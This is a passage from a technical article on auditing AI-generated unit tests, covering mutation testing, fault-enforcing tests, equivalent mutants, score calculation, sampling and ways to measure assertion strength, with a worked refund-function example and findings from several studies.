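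Flaky tests, which pass or fail depending on timing, network connections or random numbers, are harder to remove. A test that fails by chance in one run out of twenty will fail that way on about 10 of 200 mutants. Three runs on the reference version, as in *TestSuiteBench*, would miss such a test 86% of the time (0.95³), and ten runs would still miss it 60% of the time. Checking the kills probably takes less computing time than adding more reference runs. If only one test killed a mutant, the auditor can run that test again on both the mutant and the reference version, since a chance failure will seldom repeat.

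### Four outcomes for one test

A test can fail on the reference version because either the test or the reference version is wrong. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) separates these cases by running each test on a faulty version and a correct version of the same code. In the examples below, the faulty version is mutant 2, which raises the refund limit from 500 to 501.

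| Outcome | Faulty version | Correct version | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | a clerk may not refund 501 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | a clerk may refund 501 |
| Weak | passes | passes | a clerk may refund 100 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | a clerk may refund 900 |

A test can have different outcomes for different faults. The test with 100 is weak against mutant 2, but it reveals mutant 3, which replaces "or" with "and" and so stops clerks from refunding anything.

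In a mutation audit, a kill is a fault-revealing outcome. The validity filter removes both fault-enforcing and invalid tests, because they fail on the correct version of the code.

Everyday development often has no correct version to compare with, and fault-enforcing tests then do more harm than the others. Such a test passes on the faulty code, so nobody has a reason to look at it. It fails when someone fixes the fault, and that person has to work out whether the test or the fix is wrong.

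### How often AI-written tests enforce faults

Charoosaei and colleagues simulated a developer who submits a faulty change, has a model write tests for it and accepts them without reading them. They used 145 merged pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from three Python projects. Fifty came from SciPy, a scientific computing library, 50 from Qiskit, a quantum computing framework, and 45 from pandas, a data analysis library. They treated the merged code as the correct version.

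The researchers applied standard mutation operators to the functions each pull request changed and to neighbouring methods of the same class. This produced 60,780 faults, which they filtered in stages.

| Faults left after each stage | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 21,240 | 19,534 | 20,006 |
| Testable (no timeouts or loading errors) | 20,544 | 18,150 | 17,471 |
| Survived the developers' own tests | 8,512 | 8,344 | 14,679 |
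| Killable | 3,483 | 3,446 | 10,609 |
| Received a generated test | 3,483 | 3,355 | 9,578 |

The researchers dropped the faults that the developers' tests caught, because a change that fails a test would probably not have been merged. The killability stage was meant to remove equivalent mutants. A model saw the original and mutated functions and had eight attempts to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the mutant. If it never succeeded, the researchers dropped the fault.

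For each remaining fault, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, received the code from before the pull request, the faulty code from after it and the difference between the two. It did not receive the correct version. It wrote a test for the changed lines, then had up to six turns to revise it until it passed on the faulty code and covered those lines.

| Outcome of the generated tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
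|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

Fault-enforcing tests were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. The shares are uncertain because pull requests varied widely. For SciPy, the 95% interval for the fault-enforcing share runs from 8.4% to 26.2%. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one injected fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

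One of the SciPy faults reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so that a call with default settings raised an error, and the generated test asserted that it should. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests likewise expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. A reviewer who knew the library would probably have questioned the SciPy test, but the simulated developer doesn't review the tests.

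The ratio between the two kinds of test is partly a result of the experiment's design. The model revised each test until it passed on the faulty code, so a finished test could only be weak or fault-enforcing. The fault-revealing tests in the table were still failing when the model ran out of turns. The researchers kept them for the analysis, but an ordinary test-writing tool would have discarded them. Among the tests that passed on the faulty code, 21% were fault-enforcing for SciPy, 11% for Qiskit and 29% for pandas, which is closer to what a developer would have merged.

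The researchers then followed 2,480 fault-enforcing tests through up to 49 later pull requests, covering at most 14 months. At each one, they put the same fault into the newer code and ran the test again. By the end, 85.5% of the tests in SciPy, 82.8% in Qiskit and 90.9% in pandas still enforced their fault. Nearly all the others left the study because someone had rewritten the faulty code. The generated tests came to catch the fault in only seven cases, all in pandas.

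This persistence is not very surprising, because nobody in the simulation edits the generated tests, and a test of unchanged behaviour normally keeps giving the same result. It is more worrying that the developers' own tests rarely exposed the faults in the meantime. In SciPy, at least one developer test failed on the fault at some later pull request for 36.3% of fault-test pairs, compared with only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas.

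In a last experiment, the researchers let faults pile up. They started from one pull request, stepped through the later ones, and at each step added a randomly chosen fault with its fault-enforcing test, if one was available. Some runs ended with more than 20 faults in the code at once. At the end of the history, generated tests still enforced 83% to 92% of the accumulated faults. The developers' tests caught few of them:

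| Accumulated faults caught by the developers' tests | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 30.3% | 13.8% | 21.0% |
| At most | 57% | 34% | 41% |

A catch counts as confirmed if the developers' test also fails when that fault is the only one in the code. The upper figures include faults for which a test failed only when all the other faults were present. Both rows are low partly because the researchers chose only faults that had got past the developers' tests at the time. The table therefore shows how much the developers' later tests and changes helped, but it is a poor measure of how strong these suites are in general.

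Charoosaei and colleagues call the accumulation experiment a deliberately adverse stress test. They acknowledge that the faults were artificial and that many of those a test revealed were obvious and unrealistic. They tested only one small model and leave open whether a stronger one would notice more faults or copy the code's behaviour more faithfully.

### Who supplies the reference version

A mutation audit keeps only the tests that pass on a given version of the code, much as the simulated developer does. If that version contains a bug, the audit removes the tests that reveal the bug and keeps the tests that enforce it. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, ran experiments with both correct and buggy code, but they computed no mutation scores for the buggy code because of this problem.

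Suppose an agent writes both `may_refund` and its tests, and types 501 where the shop's rule has 500. Its four tests check that a clerk may refund 501 but not 502, that a manager may refund 900, and that a suspended clerk may not refund 100. If the auditor uses the agent's function as the reference version and makes the same seven changes to it, with 501 becoming 502 in mutant 2, the tests kill all seven mutants, and the suite gets a perfect score even though it checks for the wrong limit. If a colleague then adds a correct test that a clerk may not refund 501, the filter removes it.

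The reference version should therefore come from someone other than the test author. It could be an earlier release that has been in use for some time, a separate implementation, or code that a reviewer has checked against the written requirements. Even an independent reference version can be wrong. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) lists this as a threat to its experiment, since a defect in the reference solution could make correct programs look faulty and faulty ones look correct. The researchers added tests to be more confident that they could tell the two apart.

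Many projects have only one version of the code, and the agent that wrote the tests may have written that too. Step 3 keeps a list of removed tests so that, in this case, the auditor can at least have a person compare each one with the requirements. If a removed test agrees with the requirements, the reference version has a bug, and the audit should start again once someone has fixed it. Charoosaei and colleagues recommend something similar for test-writing tools, which could report a failing test as a possible fault in the code instead of repairing or discarding the test.

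### Equivalent mutants

Some surviving mutants are equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original code, so no test can detect them. For example, if a loop counts up from zero in steps of one and n is a non-negative integer, changing the loop condition from `i < n` to `i != n` does not affect the program's behavior.

No procedure can identify every equivalent mutant. To see why, take any piece of code `q` and consider this pair:

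```python
def original():
    q()
    return 0

def mutant():
    q()
    return 1
```

If `q` runs forever, neither function returns, so the two behave identically. If `q` finishes, they return different values. A procedure that could decide equivalence for every mutant could therefore also decide whether any given `q` finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. Auditors can still decide particular cases, and most cases in an audit are much easier than this one.

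Auditors also have to decide what counts as behaviour, since a mutant might return the right answer but take ten times as long. *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild* (Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues, 2024) calls a Java mutant equivalent if no test can tell it from the original through the program's public and package-level interfaces. This definition excludes tests that inspect the program's private internals or measure time, so an auditor who cares about speed would need a different one.

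Estimates of how common equivalent mutants are vary widely. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (Shu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the rate between 4% and 39%. Kushigian and colleagues judged 1,992 mutants from seven Java projects by hand and estimated a median rate of 2.97%, with a range of 1.84% to 5.24%. The work took more than 160 hours, or about five minutes per mutant.

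Even a low rate of equivalent mutants matters, because they all survive. Kushigian and colleagues give the example of a suite that kills 80% of all mutants when 5% of all mutants are equivalent. The equivalent mutants then make up a quarter of the 20% that survive. This share grows as the suite kills more mutants.

There are several ways to approximate a decision:

- **Compare the compiled code.** If a mutant and the original compile to identical instructions, they are certainly equivalent. This method is almost never wrong when it finds a match, but it finds few. Kushigian and colleagues estimate that it detected at most 5.1% of the equivalent mutants in 19 Java projects. Their own tool, which looks for ten common patterns, detected about 29%. It also needed only 325 seconds for more than a million mutants, while the compiler comparison took 2,938 hours.
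- **Ask a language model.** Shu and colleagues compared methods on 3,302 Java and 1,088 C mutants. Language models had higher F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, than all ten of the older methods. The best ones had extra training on labelled mutants, and models that received only a prompt did worse.
- **Try to kill the mutant.** One killing test settles the matter. Failed attempts prove nothing, although they become more suggestive as they add up. In the experiments of Charoosaei and colleagues, the eighth attempt added only 1.3% to 4.3% of the killable mutants.
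- **Run both versions on random inputs.** Gopinath, Alipour and colleagues, in *How Hard Does Mutation Analysis Have to Be, Anyway?*, calculate that 9,604 random inputs will expose a mutant at least 95% of the time if it differs from the original on 1% of inputs or more. This is cautious, since 299 inputs would be enough for a single difference to turn up with that probability (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05).

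Random inputs often miss boundary faults. Mutant 1 of `may_refund` differs from the original only when the amount is exactly 500. If amounts are random whole numbers from 1 to 100,000, even a sample of 9,604 has at least a 90% chance of missing the difference. The auditor may then mistake a real fault for an equivalent mutant.

High accuracy figures for language models also need scrutiny. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* describes simple preprocessing that greatly improved Meta's equivalence detector. It discarded mutants whose text was identical to the original and stripped out comments added to the mutants. In a hand-checked sample of 381 mutants, 93 differed from the original only by a misleading comment, such as one describing a bug that the code did not contain. The improvement had little to do with the model's understanding of programs.

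A sensible way to identify equivalent mutants is to compare the compiled code first, then have a model try to write tests that kill the remaining mutants, and finally have people review any that survive. Gopinath and colleagues cite error rates of up to 20% for human judgments of equivalence. According to *Sentinel* (2021), researchers usually compute the score as if no mutant were equivalent.

### From counts to a score

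Zhao and colleagues use two scores with different denominators:

- The *raw score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants generated.
- The *normalised score* is the number of killed mutants divided by the number of mutants covered, meaning those in code that the tests execute.

The raw score counts untested code against the suite. The normalised score leaves it out, so it measures how well the tests check the code they reach. Even a suite that runs only one function out of fifty gets a normalised score of 100% if it kills every mutant in that function.

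Say an auditor generates 200 mutants and the suite kills 150. People judge 20 of the 50 survivors to be equivalent. Of the 30 that remain, suppose that 10 are in code that no test runs, and that all the equivalent mutants are in code that some test does run. The suite then has four possible scores:

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 150 / 200 | 75.0% |
| Normalised | 150 / 190 | 78.9% |
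| Raw, without equivalent mutants | 150 / 180 | 83.3% |
| Normalised, without equivalent mutants | 150 / 170 | 88.2% |

All four scores are correct, and an auditor who reports "the mutation score" without a denominator could mean any of them. The most useful pair to report is probably the raw score with equivalent mutants included (75.0%), which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, and the raw score with them excluded (83.3%), which is fairer to the suite.

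If the 200 mutants are a random sample from a longer list, the score also has sampling error. For a score p based on n mutants, an approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.833 and n = 180, the margin is 5.4 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 78% to 89%. A second suite that scored 80% on a separate sample of this size would not be clearly worse.

The interval doesn't account for mistakes in judging equivalence. If 4 of the 20 mutants judged equivalent (20%) were real faults, the score would fall to 150/184, or 81.5%. If 6 of the 30 surviving mutants judged not equivalent (also 20%) were equivalent, it would rise to 150/174, or 86.2%. The interval also doesn't cover how well the suite detects other kinds of fault, including real bugs.

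### The cost in test runs

Running a one-minute test suite on 200 mutants takes 3 hours and 20 minutes on one machine. Apache Commons Math, a Java library of 95,000 lines, has 122,484 mutants and would take 85 days at the same rate.

Two shortcuts leave the score unchanged. For each mutant, the auditor can run only the tests that execute the changed line, since the others cannot kill it. The auditor can also stop at the first test that fails, although the record won't show which other tests would have killed the mutant.

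Random sampling saves far more. Gopinath and colleagues derive a sample size of 0.25 × (1.96/ε)² for a margin of error of ε at 95% confidence. The 0.25 is the maximum of p(1 − p), where p is the true score, so the formula covers the worst case, a score of 50%. The sample size doesn't depend on the size of the program, so a library with a million mutants needs no larger a sample than one with fifty thousand. The mutants don't have to be independent of each other either. Once the suite and the list of mutants are fixed, each mutant is either killed or not, and a random draw picks a killed one with a probability equal to the true score.

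Gopinath and colleagues also drew samples from the mutants of 158 open-source Java projects and compared the results with the full scores.

| Mutants sampled | Worst-case margin from the formula | Range of 95% of the observed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | −7.2 to +7.2 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | −2.1 to +1.5 points |

A margin of one point would take 9,604 mutants. The observed errors are smaller than the formula predicts, but auditors should probably still plan with the formula. The average score in these projects was 31%, and scores far from 50% vary less from sample to sample. Some of the projects may also have had barely more than 1,000 mutants, the minimum for inclusion, so a sample of 1,000 would have included nearly all of them. Commons Math is a better guide. Its true score is 74.03%, and 95% of the samples of 1,000 gave a score between 71.3% and 76.7%. This margin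 of 2.7 points matches the interval formula's result for a score of 74%.

*Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (2021) describes a Google system that makes at most one mutant per line and skips code where mutants are seldom worth a developer's time. This selection cut the median number of mutants per code change from 820 to 7. The selected mutants help a developer review a change, but they are not a random sample, so an auditor can't use them to estimate the score on the full list.

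Sampling also saves human time, which may be the larger saving. Commons Math has about 31,800 surviving mutants, and judging them all for equivalence would take some 2,650 hours at five minutes each. A random sample of 1,000 mutants leaves about 260 survivors, which one person could judge in about 22 hours.

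## Checking whether the assertions check anything

A test can kill a mutant without checking any result. Suppose a mutant of `may_refund` compares the amount with the text `"500"` instead of the number 500. Python cannot order a number and a piece of text, so the function crashes for every employee in good standing. Any test that calls it for such an employee fails, even if the test contains no assertion. Suite A, which asserts only that the result is True or False, would kill this mutant with three of its four calls.

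*Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) gives an idea of how common such kills are. The researchers ran several versions of the same tests, including one without any assertions. Together the versions killed 4,976 mutants, and the version without assertions killed 2,515 of them, or 51%. That version would therefore have earned about half the combined mutation score without comparing any values.

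These kills have some value, since a crash during testing alerts a developer. But if a refund function approves the wrong amount without crashing, only an assertion can catch it. This is one reason to record how each test failed, as in step 5 of the audit procedure. The auditor can then report assertion failures separately from crashes.

Missing assertions also account for many surviving mutants. *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* (2024) looked for survivors whose wrong value had reached a test that didn't check it. These made up between 19% and 84% of the survivors, depending on the program, with the highest share in a library called spotify-web-api (243 of 288). Adding assertions to the existing tests would kill all such mutants without any new inputs.

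### Why reading the assertions is not enough

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers could find bad assertions by reading them. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an LLM-generated assertion about its result. They had to decide whether the assertion was correct, meaning that it would never reject a right answer. The experiment was balanced between correct and incorrect assertions.

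The programmers correctly judged 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. The largest difference came from a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The incorrect assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so it would reject the right answer for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4]. Of the programmers who saw it, 10% noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct assertion accepted it.

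If one assertion in ten is wrong and reviewers do as well as these programmers, about 7% of the assertions they accept will be wrong. They will also reject about a quarter of the correct ones. Experience doesn't seem to help much, since neither years of programming nor practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy.

Adding plain-English comments to some of the assertions didn't help overall either, even when the comments described the assertions exactly. Comments that left something out made the programmers less accurate than exact comments did, and more confident than no comment at all.

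The programmers also rated how completely each assertion captured the function's behaviour. For the correct assertions, Kaufman and colleagues compared these ratings with a measure of how many injected bugs each assertion could detect. The correlation was 0.18, which is statistically significant but far too weak for the ratings to be used to identify the weak assertions in a suite.

The experiment was limited to small functions and to assertions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each of which was a general statement about a function's result for any input. An ordinary test assertion, such as "a clerk may not refund 501", is probably easier to judge. But a real suite may contain thousands of assertions, and these programmers had only ten to read.

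Ten more programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. When they decided an assertion was incorrect, they usually worked through an input on which it would fail. Auditors who need human review might therefore ask reviewers for such an input instead of a verdict.

Running the suite on the reference version finds wrong assertions more reliably, as long as some test supplies an input that exposes them. It can't find assertions that are correct but too weak, because they pass. Finding those takes further checks, the easiest of which doesn't require running any code.

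### Static rules for weak tests

A *linter* is a tool that inspects source code for suspicious patterns without running it. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) wrote one for tests in *ProgramBench*, a benchmark where agents have to rebuild an existing program by reading its documentation and trying it out. Another agent writes the tests that grade the result, and the linter flags tests that seem weak for that agent.

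The linter has 21 rules, of which 14 are high severity, 6 medium and 1 low. The table groups them, and its last column gives plausible cases where a rule would flag a sound test, since Yang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero usually means success.

| Severity | What the rule flags | Why the test is weak | A sound test it could flag |
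|---|---|---|---|
| High | No assertion, or an empty test body | Only a crash can make it fail | One that checks the result in a helper function |
| High | An assertion that is always true | It can never fail | Hardly any |
| High | An exit code of zero as the only check | A program that prints nothing passes | One for a command whose only result is its exit code |
| High | An exit code from a list of accepted values | Error codes can count as success | One for a program with several documented success codes |
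| High | "A or B" in one assertion | Either outcome passes | One where the documentation allows both |
| High | Assertions in an "if" without an "else", or in both branches | The test skips the check or adapts to whatever happens | One that has to run on several operating systems |
| High | An error handler that ignores failures | It can hide a failed assertion | One that ignores errors while deleting temporary files |
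| High | Only exit codes, lengths or "is it a number?" | Wrong content passes | One that checks whether a tool detects damaged files |
| High | A text fragment shorter than 15 characters | The fragment may occur by chance | One whose exact answer is short |
| High | A test that writes its own expected file | It may compare the output with itself | One that first saves a hand-written expected text |
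| High | An expected file that the test mentions but never compares or uses | Nothing depends on the file | One that compares the file in a helper function |
| Medium | Assertions over a list that might be empty | An empty list can pass | One that loops over a fixed list |
| Medium | Only a minimum length | Wrong content of the right length passes | One for a rule that passwords need 12 characters |
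| Medium | A file exists, with no check of its content | An empty file passes | One for a program that creates an empty marker file |
| Medium | Only negative assertions, such as "does not contain" | Empty output passes | One that checks that a log contains no password |
| Low | No note of which fault the test should catch | A reader cannot tell what it is for | Any strong test without the note |

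Two of the example tests that Yang and colleagues print from their benchmark seem to break the rules. One compresses random data with the compression tool zstd, confirms that zstd accepts the file, then changes one byte and confirms that zstd rejects it. This is a good test of damage detection, but it checks only exit codes. The other loads two people into a database and asks for those with a value above 150. It checks that the output contains "Bob" and not "Alice", but "Bob" is much shorter than 15 characters. A flag should therefore lead to a second look, as it did in *ProgramBench*, where the agent had to revise flagged tests.

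To measure the effect, the researchers ran the tests on a dummy program, a trivially incorrect version of the real one. Quality checks cut the share of tests that passed on the dummy from 18.5% to 3.7%. This drop can't be attributed to the static rules alone, because the agent also learned which of its tests failed on the real program or passed on the dummy. Four other models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the stricter tests, but their ranking did not change.

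Static rules take almost no effort to apply, but they check only the form of an assertion. The missing note is the only thing in suite A that the 21 rules would flag, because none of them covers checking a result's type. An auditor could add a rule for that, but there will always be other ways to write a weak assertion.

### Deleting whole methods

The dummy program replaces everything at once, but the same trick works on one method (a function that belongs to a class) at a time. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) calls a method *pseudo-tested* if the tests run it but none fails when its whole body is removed.

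One example is a small class that stores a number, starting at zero. One method adds to the number and another returns whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and asserts that the result is even. This test covers every line and branch, but it still passes if the body of the adding method is deleted, because the number stays at zero, which is also even.

This assertion is precise, but the test uses the wrong input. A test that added 7 and asserted that the result was odd would have caught the missing code. A pseudo-tested method is therefore a sign that something is wrong with the tests, but the auditor still has to work out whether to change the assertions or the inputs.

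The procedure, often called *extreme mutation*, is simple:

1. Find the methods that the tests run. Leave out trivial ones, such as methods that only return a stored value.
2. If a method returns nothing, empty its body. If it returns a value, make two versions that return fixed values, such as True and False, 0 and 1, or an empty text and "A".
3. Run the tests that cover the method on each version.
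4. List the method as pseudo-tested if no test fails on any version.

For `may_refund`, one version always returns true and the other always returns false. Suite B kills both and suite A kills neither, so the function is pseudo-tested under suite A. A suite that checked only that a clerk may refund 100 would kill the version that always returns false. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) calls a method partially tested if only one of the two versions survives. Niedermayr and colleagues would count such a method as tested.

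Niedermayr and colleagues applied the method to 14 open-source Java projects, six with unit tests and eight with system tests. A unit test checks a small piece of code, while a system test runs much of the program and checks the end result. They judged the share of pseudo-tested methods acceptable for unit tests but not for system tests. This difference is expected, because a system test runs many methods whose effects never appear in the output it checks. For another set of 19 open-source projects, *Extreme mutation testing in practice* cites a median of 10.1% of examined methods as pseudo-tested.

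*A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment on 21 Java projects with more than 28,000 methods. All the projects, including those with high coverage, had pseudo-tested methods. The tests also killed a significantly smaller share of ordinary mutants in these methods than in other covered methods, which suggests that extreme mutation finds the poorly tested parts of a program.

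Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods with the developers of three projects, who thought only 30 of the methods were worth more testing. The researchers also proposed better tests for some cases they considered serious, and the developers accepted all the proposals. An auditor should therefore sort the pseudo-tested methods by importance first. Niedermayr and colleagues sorted them by what each method does, rating those that compute results or store data as severe and those that close files or connections as minor.

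The main advantage of this check is speed. It needs at most two versions of each method, so a medium-sized project takes a few hours. *Descartes* (2018) describes a free extension of PIT that runs the check on Java code and lists the pseudo-tested methods, which is more useful to a developer than a bare score. But the check is coarse. Suite B without call 3 no longer checks that a manager may go above 500, yet it still kills both extreme versions of `may_refund`. For this reason, Vera-Pérez and colleagues call a method that passes the check "required" rather than "tested".

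### Tracing back from the assertions

David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed a finer measure in 2011, called *checked coverage*. It starts from each assertion and traces back through the run to find every statement that influenced the value being compared. Programmers call this set of statements a *dynamic backward slice*. As *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) describes it, the measure is:

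checked coverage = statements in at least one slice / statements that the tests executed

*Silent Success* (2026) recounts Schuler and Zeller's opening example, a test with 83% statement coverage but 0% checked coverage, because no computed result reaches a check. It reports that in their experiments, an average of 24% of the executed statements did not influence any assertion. Checked coverage was also more sensitive than the mutation score to removing assertions from test suites. Crashes probably explain some of this difference, since a mutant that crashes the program is killed even without assertions.

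Checked coverage reveals when no test checks a result, but not when a test checks it too loosely. Suite A's assertions depend on the return value of `may_refund`, which depends on every line of the function. The suite therefore has 100% checked coverage, although it killed none of the seven mutants.

*Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) avoids this problem by changing how the program runs. Its tool, Veritas, forces a branch to go the other way and counts the original outcome as checked only if a previously passing test then fails. Under suite A, forcing the suspended clerk past the suspension check gives True instead of False, but the assertion still passes, so Veritas counts the outcome as unchecked.

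Tracing is also awkward in practice. JavaSlicer, the tool used for the original measure, does not support recent versions of Java. *Covered Is Not Checked* used a newer tool, Slicer4J, and got usable output for eight of eleven systems. In one disagreement with Veritas, the trace missed a comparison between two objects because the comparison ran after the point where the tracing started. An auditor with limited time will probably learn more from changing results and seeing which assertions fail.

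### Changing only the result

*Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (Shi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents BlindSpotEval, a framework that includes a direct measure of assertions called *Oracle Strength*. (In testing, an "oracle" is whatever decides if a result is right.) To measure Oracle Strength, BlindSpotEval leaves a function's internal logic alone and changes only the value it returns or the type of error it raises. Each of these is an *obligation*, something a test ought to check.

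Fixed rules determine the changes. True becomes False, a number goes up by one, a text gets an extra word, and an empty list gets an element. An object may become one with default contents, or nothing at all (null). For errors, the tool substitutes another type of error. The score of a test file with n eligible obligations is:

Oracle Strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

The value s is 1 if an assertion fails because of the change. It is 0 if the tests still pass, or if they fail for some other reason, such as a crash. However, if a crash occurs because the tests expected the original error and got the substituted one, the researchers count it as a successful check.

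The denominator leaves out several kinds of obligation:

- those that the tests never reach
- those for which the changed code would not build or ran out of time
- returned objects whose contents a test cannot observe
- very general errors, because a test that rightly accepts any error of a general type also accepts the more specific substitute

The researchers also give no credit for an assertion if the test catches and ignores its failure. Two of them checked 100 cases by hand, and their judgments of the changes and outcomes agreed closely.

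Excluding unreached obligations has a large effect. A suite whose only test asserts that a clerk may refund 100 reaches only the last line of `may_refund`. If the function returns the opposite value there, the assertion fails, so the suite's Oracle Strength is 1 out of 1. But it kills only two of the original seven mutants. It never tests the limit, a manager or a suspended employee, and these omissions don't lower its Oracle Strength.

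Shi and colleagues used the measure on tests for 895 Java functions, which they chose for their complexity from a large collection of public code. Four models wrote the tests: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.6-flash, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. Each used four strategies:

- write the tests directly from the code
- plan the cases first, then write the tests
- plan, write, and revise once after seeing which mutants survived
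- use Panta, an existing tool that generates and repairs tests in a loop

This gave 14,320 test files, one for each combination of function, model and strategy. Of these, 10,329 (72.1%) ran successfully and contained real tests. The rest included 1,437 that failed to compile, 1,384 that failed during execution, and 1,073 in which Panta had produced only a placeholder asserting that true is true. Qwen3-Coder-30B produced more than half of the unusable files.

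The tests reached 13,256 scorable obligations, and their assertions caught the change in about 82% of them.

| What the tool changed | Share that assertions caught |
|---|---|
| Booleans | 89.9% |
| Fixed choices (enums) and class references | 86.8% |
| Text | 86.2% |
| Objects | 80.0% |
| Numbers | 78.1% |
| Lists and other collections | 71.0% |
| All returned values | 84.2% |
| Types of error | 62.5% |

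The average for objects hides how often assertions missed wrong contents. They usually caught the change when the tool replaced an object with null, but when it returned an object of the right type filled with default values, they caught only 53 of 163 changes, or 32.5%. Tests often check that an object exists without checking its contents. The sample is small, though, and up to sixteen test files can contribute the same return statement, so the 163 changes come from fewer places in the code. The result for errors has a similar cause, since a test that accepts any kind of error will pass even when the wrong one appears.

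### Missing inputs matter as much

The assertions in this experiment were better than you'd expect from how often people blame weak assertions when AI-written tests miss bugs. The larger gaps were in the inputs the tests tried. Shi and colleagues also checked which special values the tests passed to each parameter. For Booleans, the tests tried both True and False about 93% of the time. But they tried null in only 34.8% of the cases where a parameter could be null, an empty text or list in 38.8%, and a negative number in 23.8%. These three kinds of value made up three-quarters of all the special values the researchers looked for.

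For a third measure, the researchers changed the branches inside each function. They forced conditions to be true and then false, and emptied the code that handles unusual cases. Code the tests never reached scored zero, so a low score can come from missing inputs as well as weak checks.

| Part of the function | Score |
|---|---|
| "If" conditions | 0.448 |
| Statements that raise an error | 0.475 |
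| Default cases, for values that no other case covers | 0.312 |
| Catch blocks, which run after an error | 0.100 |

A test must trigger an exception to exercise a catch block, and the models' tests seldom did. The scores were low for all four models and all four strategies.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers expected a null test for every parameter that could hold null, even where a function may make no promise about null. Their analysis also couldn't determine the value of 29.3% of the arguments in the tests, and some of those may have been the missing values. Emptying a catch block that only writes to a log may change nothing that a test could detect. The scores are also on different scales. Oracle Strength uses crude changes, such as reversing True and False, and ignores everything the tests don't reach, so it tends to be high.

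Even so, method alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 84.2% for returned values and 34.8% for null inputs. There is also evidence of weak assertions, since *Leveraging Propagated Infection to Crossfire Mutants* found many surviving mutants that a new assertion would kill. An audit of an AI-written suite should look for both problems, most simply by reporting Oracle Strength next to the number of obligations the tests never reached.

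Part of the input problem seems easy to fix. When the models had to plan their cases before writing tests, coverage of null inputs rose from 33% to 66% for GPT-5.4, from 31% to 62% for Gemini-3.6-flash, and from 22% to 33% for Gemma-4-31B. Shi and colleagues repeated the experiment with two of the models on 700 simpler functions, and the tests still tended to leave out negative numbers and empty values.

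Ordinary mutation testing can miss these gaps because it may place few faults in error-handling code. As configured in this experiment, PIT made mutants for 93.0% of the "if" conditions but only 45.3% of the catch blocks and 1.4% of the statements that raise an error. An auditor checking whether a suite tests error handling should first count the mutants in that code and add some if there are too few.

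## Planting secret bugs and estimating what the suite misses

An auditor who adds faults by hand to neglected code, such as error handling, is close to planting seeded bugs. A seeded-bug audit might use ten to sixty bugs, while a mutation run may use thousands of mutants. A person or model that had no part in writing the tests chooses each bug to suit the project and keeps the list secret from the test author.

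Suppose the shop's till program checks before every refund whether the employee is suspended. In the seeded version, it checks only at login. An employee suspended mid-shift can then keep issuing refunds until they log out. No mutant of `may_refund` resembles this bug, because the function itself is still correct. To catch it, a test has to log an employee in, suspend them and then ask for a refund.

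### Before or after the author writes the tests

If the auditor plants the bug after freezing the suite, the audit works much like a mutation run. The author wrote the tests from correct code, so the result measures only the tests.

If the auditor plants the bug before the author sees the code, the audit also tests how the author responds to it.

| What the author does | Example with the till program | What it suggests |
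|---|---|---|
| Reports the bug | Warns that a suspension has no effect until the next login | The author compared the code with the shop's rules |
| Writes a failing test | Suspends a clerk who is logged in and expects a refusal | The test follows the rules and not the code |
| Ignores the bug | Suspends clerks only before they log in | The author missed the case or chose to skip it |
| Asserts the faulty behaviour | Expects refunds to go through until the clerk logs out | The author took the code as the specification |

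An author can do more than one of these, for example by reporting the bug and still writing a test that preserves it.

The same bug can be much harder to catch if it is already in the code when the model writes the tests. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the fixed version. From buggy code, the models wrote many more tests that accept the bug, and on average only 2.98% of their tests exposed it, though the share of bugs exposed by at least one test could be higher. Reasoning models tended to write more tests that accept the bug when they saw buggy code, and more tests that expose it when they saw fixed code. A stronger model could therefore look better if the auditor plants bugs after the tests are written, and worse if the auditor plants them before.

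Early planting also changes the scoring. The auditor has to keep the tests that fail on the seeded code, which a workflow that keeps only passing tests would discard. The auditor then reruns them on the clean version and credits those that pass.

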